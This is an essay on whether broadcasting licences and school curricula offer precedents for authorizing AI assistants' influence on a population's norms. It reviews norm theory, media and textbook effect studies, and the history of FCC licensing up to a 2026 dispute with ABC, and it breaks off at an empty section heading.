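# Broadcasting regulation and school curricula as precedents for authorizing influence on a whole population's norms

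## What it means to authorize influence on a whole population's norms

Broadcasting regulation is the law states use to decide who may transmit radio and television to the public, and on what terms. A school curriculum is the official statement of what schools must teach. Both give a small number of institutions unusual influence over what a population regards as normal, and states have adopted procedures intended to justify that influence, such as licences, charters, elected boards, rights of complaint, and a parent's right to take a child out of a lesson. Here, a *legitimation mechanism* means a procedure or rule of this kind, one that gives an institution a defensible claim to exercise influence.

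AI assistants, conversational systems built on language models and offered to the general public, reach an audience of comparable size, but few procedures of this kind apply to them. In December 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users by its own count, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). If each account is one person, that is about one person in seven worldwide.

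### Norms and norm influence

*Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms* (Bicchieri and Sontuoso, 2017) starts from the everyday notion of social norms as informal rules of behaviour that a particular group or society follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's more exact account, which is based on two kinds of expectation. An *empirical expectation* is a belief that other people behave in a certain way, and a *normative expectation* is a belief that other people think one ought to behave that way. A rule is a social norm when people prefer to follow it on condition that they hold both beliefs.

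A man who gives up his bus seat to an elderly passenger is following a social norm if he would stay seated in a city where nobody stood up and nobody minded. If he would stand up anyway, he is acting on a moral conviction. Bicchieri calls a practice a descriptive norm when knowing that others do it is enough to make people follow it, as with keeping to one side of an escalator.

What a person thinks is right can therefore differ from what he thinks others approve of, and the second belief often governs his conduct. In a 1972 study that the encyclopedia reports, every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Some may have overstated their willingness, since they were only answering a question. A front-page report of the survey might have changed a good deal by telling each landlord what the others thought.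 Persuading landlords that unmarried couples make acceptable tenants would have changed nothing, because they already thought so.

*Norm influence* means changing what people in a population think is expected, acceptable or right, whether or not anyone intends the change. This definition is broader than Bicchieri's account because it includes private convictions as well as expectations about others.

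Persuading one person is different from changing a population's norms. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults write advice on strangers' dilemmas, some after a conversation of up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest after reading fixed text that drew on the same three models. Those who had conversed gave more weight to personal values relative to social ones immediately afterwards, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but the difference had almost disappeared by the next task. The questionnaire measured people's own priorities, not what they thought other Americans approve of, so the result shows only a brief change in individuals. For a norm to change, the shift would have to last, or recur across many people, and then affect how they treat one another.

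Norms also differ from laws in that nobody designed them. The encyclopedia compares them to a grammar, which also specifies what is acceptable without having been designed. Norms can change abruptly, as the norm about smoking in company did, but nobody has a simple way to amend one on purpose. So it makes little sense to ask who authorized a norm. But one can ask who authorized an institution with unusual power to change norms, and broadcasting law and curriculum law are attempts to answer that question.

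### Why a user's consent cannot settle the matter

Users' consent cannot be enough to authorize an assistant's influence on norms, because norms hold between people. Users choose the assistant, accept its terms and can stop using it, which may be enough to authorize many of the other things it does to them.

Suppose that a very popular assistant, when asked about ageing parents, habitually treats a care home as the ordinary choice and nursing a parent at home as an unusual sacrifice. Its users may not notice, but over some years people in their towns change their minds about what a daughter owes her mother. The mothers grow old under the new expectation without having been asked about it, and many can't opt out by cancelling the assistant because they have never used it.

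A model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, gives the route a mathematical form. The three researchers, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, represent each person's values as a point in space and move it at every time step:

new values = old values + random drift + *w*(neighbours' average − own values) + *α*(assistant's picture of the user − own values) + *l*(values that suit current conditions − own values)

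The weight *w* is the pull of a person's social circle, *α* the pull of the assistant, and *l* the rate at which people learn from experience. The published version gives everyone an assistant, though the researchers remark that this assumption is easy to relax. If one woman has no assistant, her *α* is zero, but her neighbours still influence her, and their values already carry the pull of their assistants. If *w* is 0.1 (an illustrative value) and her neighbours have moved one unit away from her, she moves a tenth of a unit towards them at the next step. The model assumes that assistants influence their users, so it is not evidence that they do change norms. Given that assumption, however, it shows that avoiding assistants does not protect a person from their influence. The model also does not require a developer who wants to promote particular values. Each assistant pulls its user back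 towards a record of that user's own earlier values, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that one result could be a population stuck with values that no longer fit its circumstances.

Writing is another possible route. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which language models influenced the views and judgments that people expressed in text. Other people read that text as the opinion of a colleague or a cousin. If enough of it leans one way, a reader who has never used an assistant may revise her idea of what people around her think, which is a normative expectation. The trials studied the writing, and this effect on readers is conjecture.

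An AI practitioner quoted in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) said of research that uses people's data, "You cannot get individual consent for every single person." Researchers can at least honor a refusal by leaving that person's data out. Individual consent is harder to apply to a change in a town's norms, because no single resident can be excluded from it. One resident's refusal either blocks the change for everybody or has no effect.

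Even among users, consent is more limited than it appears. In the experiment on strangers' dilemmas, participants' opinions of the assistants did not predict whose priorities had shifted. A person can agree to use a service without knowing that it is shifting her priorities.

The same reasoning applies to novels and sermons, however, because nobody consents to their effects on norms either. If individual consent is the wrong test for norm influence, then either another test is needed or norm influence needs no authority at all.

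### Five sources of authority

Five candidates recur in the institutions that later sections describe. All of them are familiar from ordinary life.

Election is the most obvious way to authorize influence on a population's norms. Residents choose a town council, and the council bans smoking in playgrounds. Someone who voted for the losing side can still accept the ban, because she had a vote and will have another. But the council's authority stops at the town boundary, and a majority that votes on norms will tend to vote for its own.

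People accept expert advice without having voted for the expert. A patient who asks how much wine is too much accepts the doctor's answer because the doctor knows about livers. But the doctor has no comparable knowledge of whether it is rude to refuse a toast. Much advice about how to live mixes questions of fact with questions about norms, and people easily extend their trust in an expert from the facts to the norms.

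A driving examiner gets her power through legal delegation, not election. A legislature set up an agency by statute, and the agency appointed her and told her which faults to count. She may fail a candidate for ignoring a red light but not for his politics. This kind of authority is only as good as the statute, and it works best where legislators can specify fairly exactly what the official should look for.

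A committee planning a town's remembrance ceremony uses representation of social groups when it gives one seat each to the churches, the mosque, the veterans' club and the schools. Groups that would lose every vote still get a voice. But someone has to decide which groups are on the list, and a resident who belongs to none of them has no seat.

Finally, authority can come from individual choice. A book club has a say over what its members read because they joined and can leave. A company with a popular product can claim this source of authority more readily than any other, but it has the same problem as consent, in that it extends only to the people who chose.

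Institutions usually combine several of these, and one can make up for what another lacks. A council may take a doctor's advice on smoke and still decide for itself about smoking in playgrounds.

### Whether influence needs permission

On one view, influence on this scale needs public authorization, whatever its content. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for this view by separating two questions that writers on AI tend to conflate. *Alignment* concerns whether a system pursues the right objectives and behaves safely. *Legitimacy* concerns what right somebody had to set those objectives for everyone else, which a company could be unable to answer even if its system is well aligned. Abiri's example is social media, where platforms made it far easier to speak and find an audience, but people still asked why a handful of firms should decide who gets heard. The firms responded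 with written rules and appeals, and Meta set up an Oversight Board that gives reasoned rulings much as a court does. Abiri concludes that such procedures can justify how a company uses its power over public speech, but not why it should have that power. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the document in which the developer Anthropic sets out how its assistant Claude should behave, arguing that publishing the rules is different from having democratic authority to write them.

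*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), a lecture in political philosophy, offers a reason why a company's influence on norms should need authorization when norms in general never did. Language, custom and law shape what everyone can say and do, but they change slowly and no one person controls them. Matchmakers, critics and media companies exert control deliberately and adapt it to the people they deal with, but only over a limited circle. According to the lecture, large algorithmic systems combine this deliberate control with society-wide reach, so one executive's decision can alter how billions of people deal with each other. Unlike the influence of language or custom, this influence has a holder who can be authorized.

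Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean the widespread belief that power is rightful. This weakens his argument, because a skilful propagandist can produce that belief, so public acceptance of an institution does not prove that its claim to power is defensible. His argument also does not lead directly to a government licence. He asks for public authorship of the rules "or credible substitutes for it", including legal limits on companies' rulebooks and ways for the public to contest them.

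Opponents point out that newspapers, churches and novelists have always shaped norms without asking permission. A rule requiring permission would apply to all of them. Limiting the rule to large-scale influence does not obviously help, since a novelist would then need a licence once her book became popular.

Requiring permission would also tend to burden the wrong people. Many norms are bad, such as those that discriminate against women and minorities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples. People who set out to change such a norm start as a minority. If they had needed authorization from the majority that held the norm, through an election or a council of established groups, many would not have got it.

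Requiring permission for influence also gives power to the body that grants it. A government that can permit influence can also refuse it, and governments have a standing interest in norms that suit them. John Milton attacked the licensing of books in *Areopagitica* (1644), and England let press licensing lapse in 1695. A licensor's mistakes affect every newspaper at once, so readers cannot escape them by switching papers. John Stuart Mill raised a similar worry about schools in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted the state to insist that children receive an education, but feared that a state which also directed the teaching would mould people to be alike.

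The underlying disagreement is about what needs justifying. Defenders of private speech hold that persuasion, unlike compulsion, needs no justification because the listener remains free to say no. According to the lecture, shaping people's beliefs and desires is itself a form of power and needs justification whether or not anyone is forced.

The private-speech argument succeeds as an objection to any general rule that influence needs permission. It is weaker as a defence of every particular holder of influence, because it assumes, perhaps wrongly, that there are many speakers and that listeners can tell when someone is trying to influence them and can turn elsewhere. Even where those assumptions fail, its warning about the licensor still applies, and counts against any remedy that puts a minister in charge of content. Much therefore depends on whether a public body can confer influence and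 attach duties to it without dictating what people hear. States have tried to do this in broadcasting and schooling, with mixed results.

### Five questions for any mechanism

The later sections put the same five questions to each arrangement.

- Who grants the power? It may be a legislature, a regulator, a local board or the audience itself, and the answer usually shows which of the five sources of authority the institution relies on.
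- What duty comes with it? A grant without a duty is a gift. A duty too vague for anyone to detect a breach comes to much the same.
- Who is shielded from whom? Some rules protect an audience from a broadcaster, or pupils from a teacher. Others protect the broadcaster or the teacher from ministers, and a rule that does one of these jobs can undo the other.
- Who can complain? If only customers can, the people whom norm influence reaches at second hand have no standing.
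- How is the power withdrawn? A licence can expire and voters can remove a board. The threat has to be credible, which is hard when millions of people would miss the service, and it must not be so easy to carry out that a government can use it against an institution that has merely annoyed it.

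## Evidence that broadcasts and curricula change norms

The question of who authorizes broadcasters and schools to influence norms matters only if they do influence them, which is hard to prove. People choose what to watch, so a programme's viewers may have shared its outlook before they saw it. Governments often rewrite textbooks when opinion is already changing. Most of the best studies use cases in which a channel or textbook, by administrative accident, reached some places years before others.

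### How a staggered roll-out isolates an effect

Between 2004 and 2010 the Chinese government replaced the senior high school curriculum, a few provinces at a time, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' political and social beliefs. In 2013, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces for *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They studied those who had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Students who started the year before their province switched used the old politics textbook for all three years, while those who started a year later used the new one.

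Comparing those two students is not enough, because people a year apart in age may differ anyway. The researchers also need to compare the same two year groups in a province that did not switch at that point. Suppose, with invented figures, that average trust in officials rises from 3.0 to 3.3 between two year groups in a province that changes its books, and from 3.1 to 3.2 in a province that keeps the old ones. Trust would probably have risen by 0.1 without the new books, so their estimated effect is 0.2. Economists call this *difference in differences*. When provinces switch in different years, researchers can repeat the comparison at several dates, so they don't mistake a national event that changed everyone's opinions in one year for an effect of the textbooks. A local shock, such as the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, would have affected pupils a year apart in much the same way.

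Cantoni and colleagues made all these comparisons at once with a regression:

attitude = year-group effect + province effect + *β* × (new curriculum) + individual variation

The term "new curriculum" equals 1 for students who used the new books and 0 for the rest. The year-group effect accounts for anything students of the same age share across the country, and the province effect accounts for lasting differences between provinces such as Beijing and Yunnan. The remaining difference between the two groups of students, *β*, is the effect of the curriculum.

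The method assumes that without the reform, attitudes in the switching provinces would have kept pace with attitudes elsewhere. Nobody can observe this directly, and the provinces did not switch at random. Each waited until it had trained teachers and prepared materials, and richer provinces tended to switch first. The researchers therefore tested the assumption indirectly. Attitudes had not been drifting in the government's direction before the switch, and they changed abruptly with the first year group to use the new books. Controlling for provincial income did not change the result. Trust rose in government officials but not in banks, foreign investors or non-governmental organizations, as one would expect if the books' content caused the change.

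Other findings about the media can be challenged on this point. For example, *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* questions whether reality television caused a decline in teenage childbearing.

*Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that the standard regression can also give biased results when places adopt something at different times and the effect varies. The regression uses places that switched early as a comparison for places that switched later. If the effect is still growing in the early places, the regression counts that growth as part of the general trend. This is less of a worry in the Chinese case, because the change was about as large for later year groups as for the first one.

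### What the Chinese textbooks changed

Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, rated China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. On trust in local government, the share of students who answered 4 on a five-point scale was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new curriculum. The differences also appeared among older students, who had left school earlier, so they lasted much longer than the shift in priorities that followed a short conversation with an AI assistant.

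Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a *persuasion rate*, which is the percentage of people who came to hold a view because of the curriculum, out of those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across their questions was 8 percent. At that rate, if 50 students would otherwise have distrusted the courts, the curriculum led four of them to trust the courts. Students may have changed their views partly because they learned new information. The word "election" appeared twice in the old politics textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones knew more about China's local elections.

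The new books did not have all the effects the government wanted. National identity and views of ethnic minorities showed no statistically significant change. The books urged pupils to protect the environment, but environmental attitudes moved slightly in the opposite direction, though this change was not significant either. Political activity barely differed between the two groups, although students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks and bonds.

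The main weakness is the sample, which comes from a single elite university where only 18.6 percent of undergraduates answered. A follow-up survey on paper reached 347 students who had not answered the first one. Eight of twelve effects were in the same direction as in the first survey, but two, on political behaviour and on the judgment of ordinary people, were quite different.

The students may also have learned what to say without changing their minds. Cantoni and colleagues doubt this, since answers spread across the whole scale and many were unflattering to the government. But they note that a state's power to change what people consider acceptable to say could be important in itself. Such a change would also count as influence on norms, even if nobody's private opinion had changed.

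### Influence that nobody ordered

Some broadcasts are meant to change behaviour, such as the anti-smoking messages that American stations carried under the fairness doctrine, but soap operas are made mostly to hold an audience. In Brazil, Rede Globo had a near monopoly on making them, and its signal spread from 4 of the country's 3,659 census areas in 1970 to 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, coded the plots of 115 Globo serials from the two most popular time slots. Among leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one, at a time when Brazilian women were having far more children.

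The researchers then used census data on women aged 15 to 49 to see whether births fell when the signal arrived. In an area that Globo reached, a woman was 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of about 6 percent. Two extra years of education had a similar effect. The reduction came from women over 25, who stopped having children sooner, and it was largest among poorer and less educated women. La Ferrara and colleagues (2012) also reported this pattern in the published version.

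Globo went to richer areas first, so the timing was not random. But births did not start to fall before the signal arrived, and an area's future coverage did not predict its current fertility. Brazilian governments also gave television licences to allies as political favours, which was useful to researchers because these favours had no obvious connection with local birth rates.

The evidence that the stories made the difference is weaker, and La Ferrara and colleagues call it suggestive. A leading character's name was among the twenty most popular children's names in 33 percent of areas with Globo, against 8.5 percent of areas without it. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births, but SBT also had a much smaller audience, which could explain the result equally well. The census recorded births and not opinions, so the study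 cannot show whether women changed their own wishes or their idea of what other people thought normal.

Nobody seems to have planned the effect on family size. The military government wanted to populate remote border regions and had no interest in promoting family planning. Some scriptwriters did use their plots to promote women's independence, but the serials did not address family planning directly. La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that the families may have been small partly for convenience, since a plot that follows four or five households becomes unmanageable if each has six children. Prior approval of content does little to control an influence that the censor has not thought of. Censors read scripts throughout this period and blocked one serial, *Roque Santeiro*, because its author was a communist, but they let the childless heroines through.

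Cable television in rural India may have had a similar influence. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) followed 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, and 21 of them gained cable during that time. Where cable arrived, women became less accepting of domestic violence and expressed a weaker preference for sons. They also reported more autonomy and had fewer children, and more girls enrolled in school. In an earlier version of the paper, Jensen and Oster compared some of the effects to those of about five years of education.

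Those results are less secure than the Brazilian ones. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and reproduced most of it from the original data and code. But they found errors in how Jensen and Oster constructed the enrolment figures, and the effects on autonomy and on tolerance of violence shrank when they built the measures differently. They also doubted that the study had enough statistical power. Only 21 villages changed status, so a few unusual ones could strongly affect the averages. Cable had no effect on uneducated women, whereas in Brazil the least educated responded most, so these studies don't establish a general rule about who is easiest to influence.

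### Private beliefs and perceived norms

An experiment in Rwanda directly measured what people believed others approve of, which none of these studies did. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) compared people who listened to a radio soap opera about prejudice and violence between two fictional communities with a control group who listened to one about health. Both groups heard a soap opera, so the comparison separates the effect of the message from the effect of listening to the radio.

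Paluck found that, after a year, listeners to the reconciliation drama had different perceptions of social norms on matters such as marriage between groups, open dissent and trust, and also behaved differently. Their personal beliefs had changed little, so a survey of private opinion alone would have found little effect. In Bicchieri's terms, the programme changed listeners' normative expectations, and their behaviour followed those expectations.

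The result may not carry over to ordinary listening. Paluck found signs that group discussion and emotion played a part, and someone who listens alone has nobody to discuss the programme with. The study also tested only one programme, in Rwanda, where neighbours had taken part in the 1994 genocide and people may have had unusual reasons to pay attention to what others would tolerate.

American biology lessons, by contrast, produced a large change in private belief. In *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, the economist Benjamin Arold (2022) compared students in adjacent year groups when reforms of state science standards expanded or reduced the teaching of evolution. He treats the timing of the reforms as largely accidental because it depended on factors such as election dates and board members' terms of office. Arold estimates that comprehensive coverage, compared with none, raised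 acceptance of evolution in adulthood by 33 percentage points. Because this estimate compares two extremes, smaller reforms should produce smaller changes. The standards also specify what teachers ought to cover, which may differ from what they taught.

The evolution lessons did not make people less religious or change their political attitudes. In China, too, the textbooks raised trust in officials but not trust in general. Curricula seem to change opinions on the subjects they teach but affect a person's wider outlook less than their supporters or opponents might expect. Evolution is also a question of fact, so a school could not necessarily change pupils' views on marriage or patriotism by 33 points.

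### Small shifts and large totals

The best-known study of television and politics, DellaVigna and Kaplan's *The Fox News Effect* (2007), found that a new channel had a small effect on how people voted. Fox News, a conservative American channel, began broadcasting in 1996 and was on cable in 20 percent of towns by late 2000. The study compared the change in presidential votes between 1996 and 2000 across 9,256 towns. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in towns without it. A shift of that size was enough to matter in the 2000 election, when George W. Bush won Florida by 537 votes.

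The comparison involves only two elections, so it avoids the problem with staggered regressions. But cable companies decided where to carry the channel, and the researchers have to assume that those decisions were unrelated to voting trends after adjusting for measurable differences between towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimate that Fox News persuaded anywhere from 3 to 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is measured. If fewer people watched, the same change in votes means that the channel persuaded a larger share of them. The study measures votes rather than norms, though a channel that can change votes can probably also change which opinions its viewers consider respectable.

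Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the effect with new data. They used Fox News's position in the cable line-up, which affects how much people watch it but which viewers did not choose. They estimate that the effect grew between 2000 and 2008, as more people watched and the channel became more conservative. They also estimate that the channel would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. If so, it was not simply giving its audience what they wanted, and its influence was less accidental than Globo's.

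In Brazil, a reduction of 0.6 percentage points in a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year would also go unnoticed in any one family, but among a million women it means 6,000 fewer births a year. Between 1970 and 1991 the average number of children that women aged 15 to 49 had borne fell by about 0.6, and Globo's arrival in an area accounted for only about 0.03, or a twentieth of that decline. The share would probably be higher for women who had been able to receive Globo throughout their adult lives, but most of the decline would have happened without it.

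## Broadcast licences held on condition of serving the public interest

Congress tightened federal control of broadcasting in 1927 because stations were interfering with each other's signals. It had no evidence that radio changed norms. A 1912 law required stations to hold a licence, but in 1926 a federal court ruled that the Secretary of Commerce could not restrict a station to a particular frequency or schedule. About 200 new stations went on air within months, while existing ones raised their power or moved to better frequencies. In many places listeners heard two programmes at once, or only a whistle.

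The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could license a station only if doing so would serve the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". Legislators took the phrase from laws on railways and utilities, where it governed questions such as whether a district needed another line, and did not define it for broadcasting. The Act also barred the commission from censoring programmes. The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and kept both provisions. The FCC therefore cannot censor what a station says, but it must judge whether the station has served the public, which is hard to do without considering what the station said.

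### From grant to revocation

The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief in its dispute with the television network ABC, describes the current rules. A licence gives a station exclusive use of a frequency in one area, free of charge and usually for eight years. In return, the station accepts *public-interest obligations*. It must keep certain records open to inspection and give election candidates equal opportunities for airtime. It must not distort the news, broadcast hoaxes or indecent material, or discriminate in employment. The FCC licenses stations, not networks, so its power over ABC comes mainly from the eight stations ABC owns.

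The FCC must renew an expiring licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations of the law or the FCC's rules, and has no pattern of lesser ones. Opponents with a sufficient stake can file a *petition to deny*, and anyone can send comments. If a substantial question of fact remains, the FCC must hold a hearing. The old licence stays in force until the hearing and any court appeal are over.

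Revoking a licence before it expires is harder than refusing to renew it, because the Communications Act puts the burden of proof in a revocation on the FCC, while at a renewal hearing the burden normally falls on the station. But an FCC rule lets the agency demand an early renewal application whenever it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation", so it can make a station defend its licence years before the ordinary renewal date.

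The FCC's authority, like a driving examiner's, is delegated by law. Congress wrote its instructions, the president nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them. But the FCC has no equivalent of the examiner's list of faults for its most important judgment, which is whether a broadcaster serves the public interest.

### Scarcity and Coase's objection

American newspapers need no licence, so the courts had to justify treating radio differently. The Supreme Court did so in *NBC v. United States* (1943), when it upheld FCC limits on the contracts through which networks controlled local stations. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants to broadcast, so somebody has to choose among the applicants, and Congress could tell the FCC to choose those who would serve the public best. He held that the law made the FCC responsible for the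 composition of radio traffic as well as for preventing interference between signals. He added that the case would be different if the FCC had chosen applicants by their political views. The Court relied on scarcity again in 1969 to uphold the fairness doctrine.

The economist Ronald Coase attacked this reasoning in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). He argued that land and paper are scarce too, but are allocated by price rather than by officials judging what each applicant intends to do with them. Coase blamed the chaos of the 1920s on a lack of property rights. If the law defined a right to use a frequency in a given area and let the holder sell it, interference could be treated much like trespass, and frequencies would tend to pass to whoever valued them most. The government could auction these rights without reviewing any programmes.

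Coase's argument refutes the claim that scarcity obliges officials to supervise content. Scarcity makes it necessary to choose among applicants, and an auction is one way to do so. The United States has auctioned frequencies since 1994, mostly for mobile telephones. But a rich person with a cause might outbid everyone else, and being able and willing to pay the most gives a bidder no particular claim to influence other people's norms.

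Defenders of the obligations now often describe them as one side of a bargain. *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC* (Noveck, 2026) reports a television interview in which Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said that broadcasters get free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars and have to operate in the public interest in exchange. One difficulty is that many present owners bought their stations at prices that included the value of the licence, so only an earlier holder got the access for free. Another is that the parties to a bargain should be able to tell what they agreed to. *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026), a filing by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, calls the public-interest standard "hopelessly vague".

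### Three stations that lost their licences

The vagueness of the public-interest standard did little to protect early broadcasters. John Brinkley, a Kansas doctor who got rich by transplanting goat glands into men, owned radio station KFKB. Several times a day he read out letters from listeners, diagnosed patients he had never seen, and prescribed his own numbered remedies, on which druggists paid him a commission. In 1930 the Federal Radio Commission refused to renew KFKB's licence because Brinkley ran the station for his own benefit and endangered his listeners' health. He argued that this was censorship. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1931 because nobody had inspected his programmes before they aired. The commission had only considered his past conduct, as it had to when deciding whether to renew his licence.

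The next case was about opinions. Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used his church's station to denounce city officials, judges, Catholics and Jews. Some of his charges of corruption had substance. The commission refused to renew the licence in 1931, and in *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932) the same appeals court upheld the refusal. It reasoned that Shuler was still free to say what he liked, but had no right to keep using a radio frequency to do so. A year earlier the Supreme Court had struck down an order closing a Minneapolis newspaper that published a similar mixture of scandal and antisemitism, so a broadcaster could lose his station for material that American law protected in print.

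In both cases the court distinguished censorship, which happens before a broadcast, from judging a station's record afterwards. This distinction matters less to broadcasters who want to keep their licences, because they can learn from past decisions what not to say. Shuler's loss of his licence showed other ministers with stations what could put theirs at risk.

For decades, the only outsiders who could formally oppose a licence were rivals who would lose money and stations whose signals would suffer interference. Viewers had no such right. In Jackson, Mississippi, the television station WLBT promoted segregation, though about 45 percent of its potential audience was Black. It was also accused of cutting off network programmes about civil rights, once with a notice blaming technical trouble. In 1964, after volunteers had monitored a week of the station's programmes, the United Church of Christ,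 a Protestant denomination, and local Black residents petitioned against renewing its licence. The FCC denied them a hearing and renewed the licence for a probationary year.

The appeals court reversed that decision in *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966). Warren Burger, later chief justice, wrote that the FCC alone could not be relied on to represent listeners, so representatives of the audience must have standing, the legal right to take part in the case. The FCC held a hearing and renewed the licence again. In 1969 the court overturned that renewal and told the FCC to invite other applicants. An interim non-profit group took over in 1971, seven years after the petition, and the contest for a permanent licence lasted most of the decade.

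Audience standing also let viewers win concessions without a ruling. In 1969 Black groups in Texarkana withdrew a petition against the station KTAL in return for promises about its programmes and hiring. KTAL agreed because a hearing would have been expensive and its outcome uncertain. Many people would approve of that result, but groups with worse aims could use the same pressure just as effectively.

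### News distortion and equal time

From 1969 the FCC developed a policy against *news distortion* that was meant to keep the agency from judging whether reports were true. A complainant needs evidence from outside the broadcast, such as testimony that an editor ordered a reporter to falsify a story. The distortion must be deliberate, concern a significant matter, and involve the station's owners or managers. Inaccuracy or slant alone does not meet this test.

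In *The FCC's Broadcast News Distortion Rules* (2001), the communication scholar Chad Raphael counted 120 decisions under the news distortion policy between 1969 and 1999, of which 12 went against the broadcaster. This count cannot show how much influence the policy had, because it leaves out any stories that newsrooms dropped for fear of a complaint.

Carr once called news distortion "a very, very narrow rule", according to Lawfare. Soon after he became chairman in 2025, he reopened a complaint that the FCC had already rejected, about how CBS edited an interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's owner, Paramount, needed FCC approval for a merger at the time. That July it paid $16 million to settle Donald Trump's private lawsuit over the interview, and the FCC approved the merger three weeks later. This sequence does not prove that the settlement led to the approval, but it shows why a company might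 concede before anyone decides whether it broke a rule.

The more exact *equal-time rule* requires a station that lets one candidate appear to offer rivals for the same office an equal opportunity if they ask for it. Congress exempted genuine news programmes in 1959, after the FCC had applied the rule to newscasts. Without the exemption, a station that interviewed one candidate might have to offer time to a dozen others, and the easiest way to comply would be to interview none. The rule's reach therefore depends largely on who decides what counts as news.

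### The equal-time inquiry into The View

In February 2026 James Talarico, a Texas Democrat running for the Senate, was a guest on ABC's daytime talk show The View. The FCC opened an investigation into whether the show had broken the equal-time rule, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The FCC had ruled in 2002 that The View was a genuine news programme. According to *ABC Learns from Past Mistakes* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group Free Press, the FCC nevertheless ordered ABC's Houston station to file a formal request asking whether the exemption for such programmes applied.

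An agency can reconsider a ruling after 24 years, because a talk show may change in that time. But reopening the question did harm even without a decision, since the producers no longer knew what the consequences of inviting a candidate would be. ABC told the FCC that the show had changed how it evaluated potential guests. The Columbia Journalism Review called this admission of self-censorship seemingly unprecedented for a media organization.

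### The early renewal order

In 2025, after ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Carr threatened on a podcast that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and ABC took Kimmel off the air for about a week. On 23 April 2026 Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of an expectant widow. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, records that Donald and Melania Trump both attacked him online on 27 April. The next day the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, ordered ABC's eight stations to apply within thirty days to renew licences that were due to expire between 2028 and 2031.

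On 28 May the stations complied, under protest, with the FCC's demand for early licence renewal. TV Technology's *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'* reports a letter in which one station wrote that the FCC had not made such a demand in over fifty years. The same day, the FCC published a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public-interest obligations, including the ban on news distortion. Anna Gomez, its only Democratic commissioner, replied that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests" and urged broadcasters to ignore the threats.

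Viewers could now comment on renewal, and about 95 percent of the 153,318 comments supported it, according to TV Technology's *ABC Files First Amendment Lawsuit Against FCC*. The figure is poor evidence of public opinion because the stations had run commercials asking viewers to write in. The comments also did not oblige the FCC to do anything.

ABC sued on 18 August, arguing that the order punished speech protected by the First Amendment. The FCC replied that its investigation of ABC's parent company, Disney, had nothing to do with Kimmel's joke. Carr had told Disney in March 2025 that the agency was looking into possible race and sex discrimination in the company's employment practices. Courts have long accepted that intentional discrimination can justify refusing a renewal. The FCC considered Disney's latest answers, received on 21 April 2026, deficient and said it was permitted to use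 an early renewal to obtain more information. It also argued that the order did not harm ABC, since the stations could keep broadcasting throughout, even while appealing a refusal.

The timing supports both sides. The investigation began more than a year before Kimmel's joke, so the joke cannot have caused it. But the order came one day after the president's attack. By the FCC's own account, its staff did not send Disney a full written explanation of what was wrong with the answers until 15 May, more than two weeks after the order. ABC said it had produced over 11,000 pages on an agreed schedule without hearing any complaint. TechFreedom argued that if the FCC had evidence of discrimination, it should bring an ordinary enforcement case.

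The FCC also raised a procedural defence. By law, challenges to its orders go to the appeals courts, and only after the full commission has reviewed any decision by its staff. The D.C. Circuit (2026), the appeals court that hears most licensing cases, had applied the requirement for full-commission review to a different Media Bureau order in July. ABC's lawyer answered that the commission could leave a request for review undecided indefinitely, according to CBS News' *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*. If the FCC was right, ABC would have remained under threat for as long as the commissioners chose not to decide.

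### The injunction and its limits

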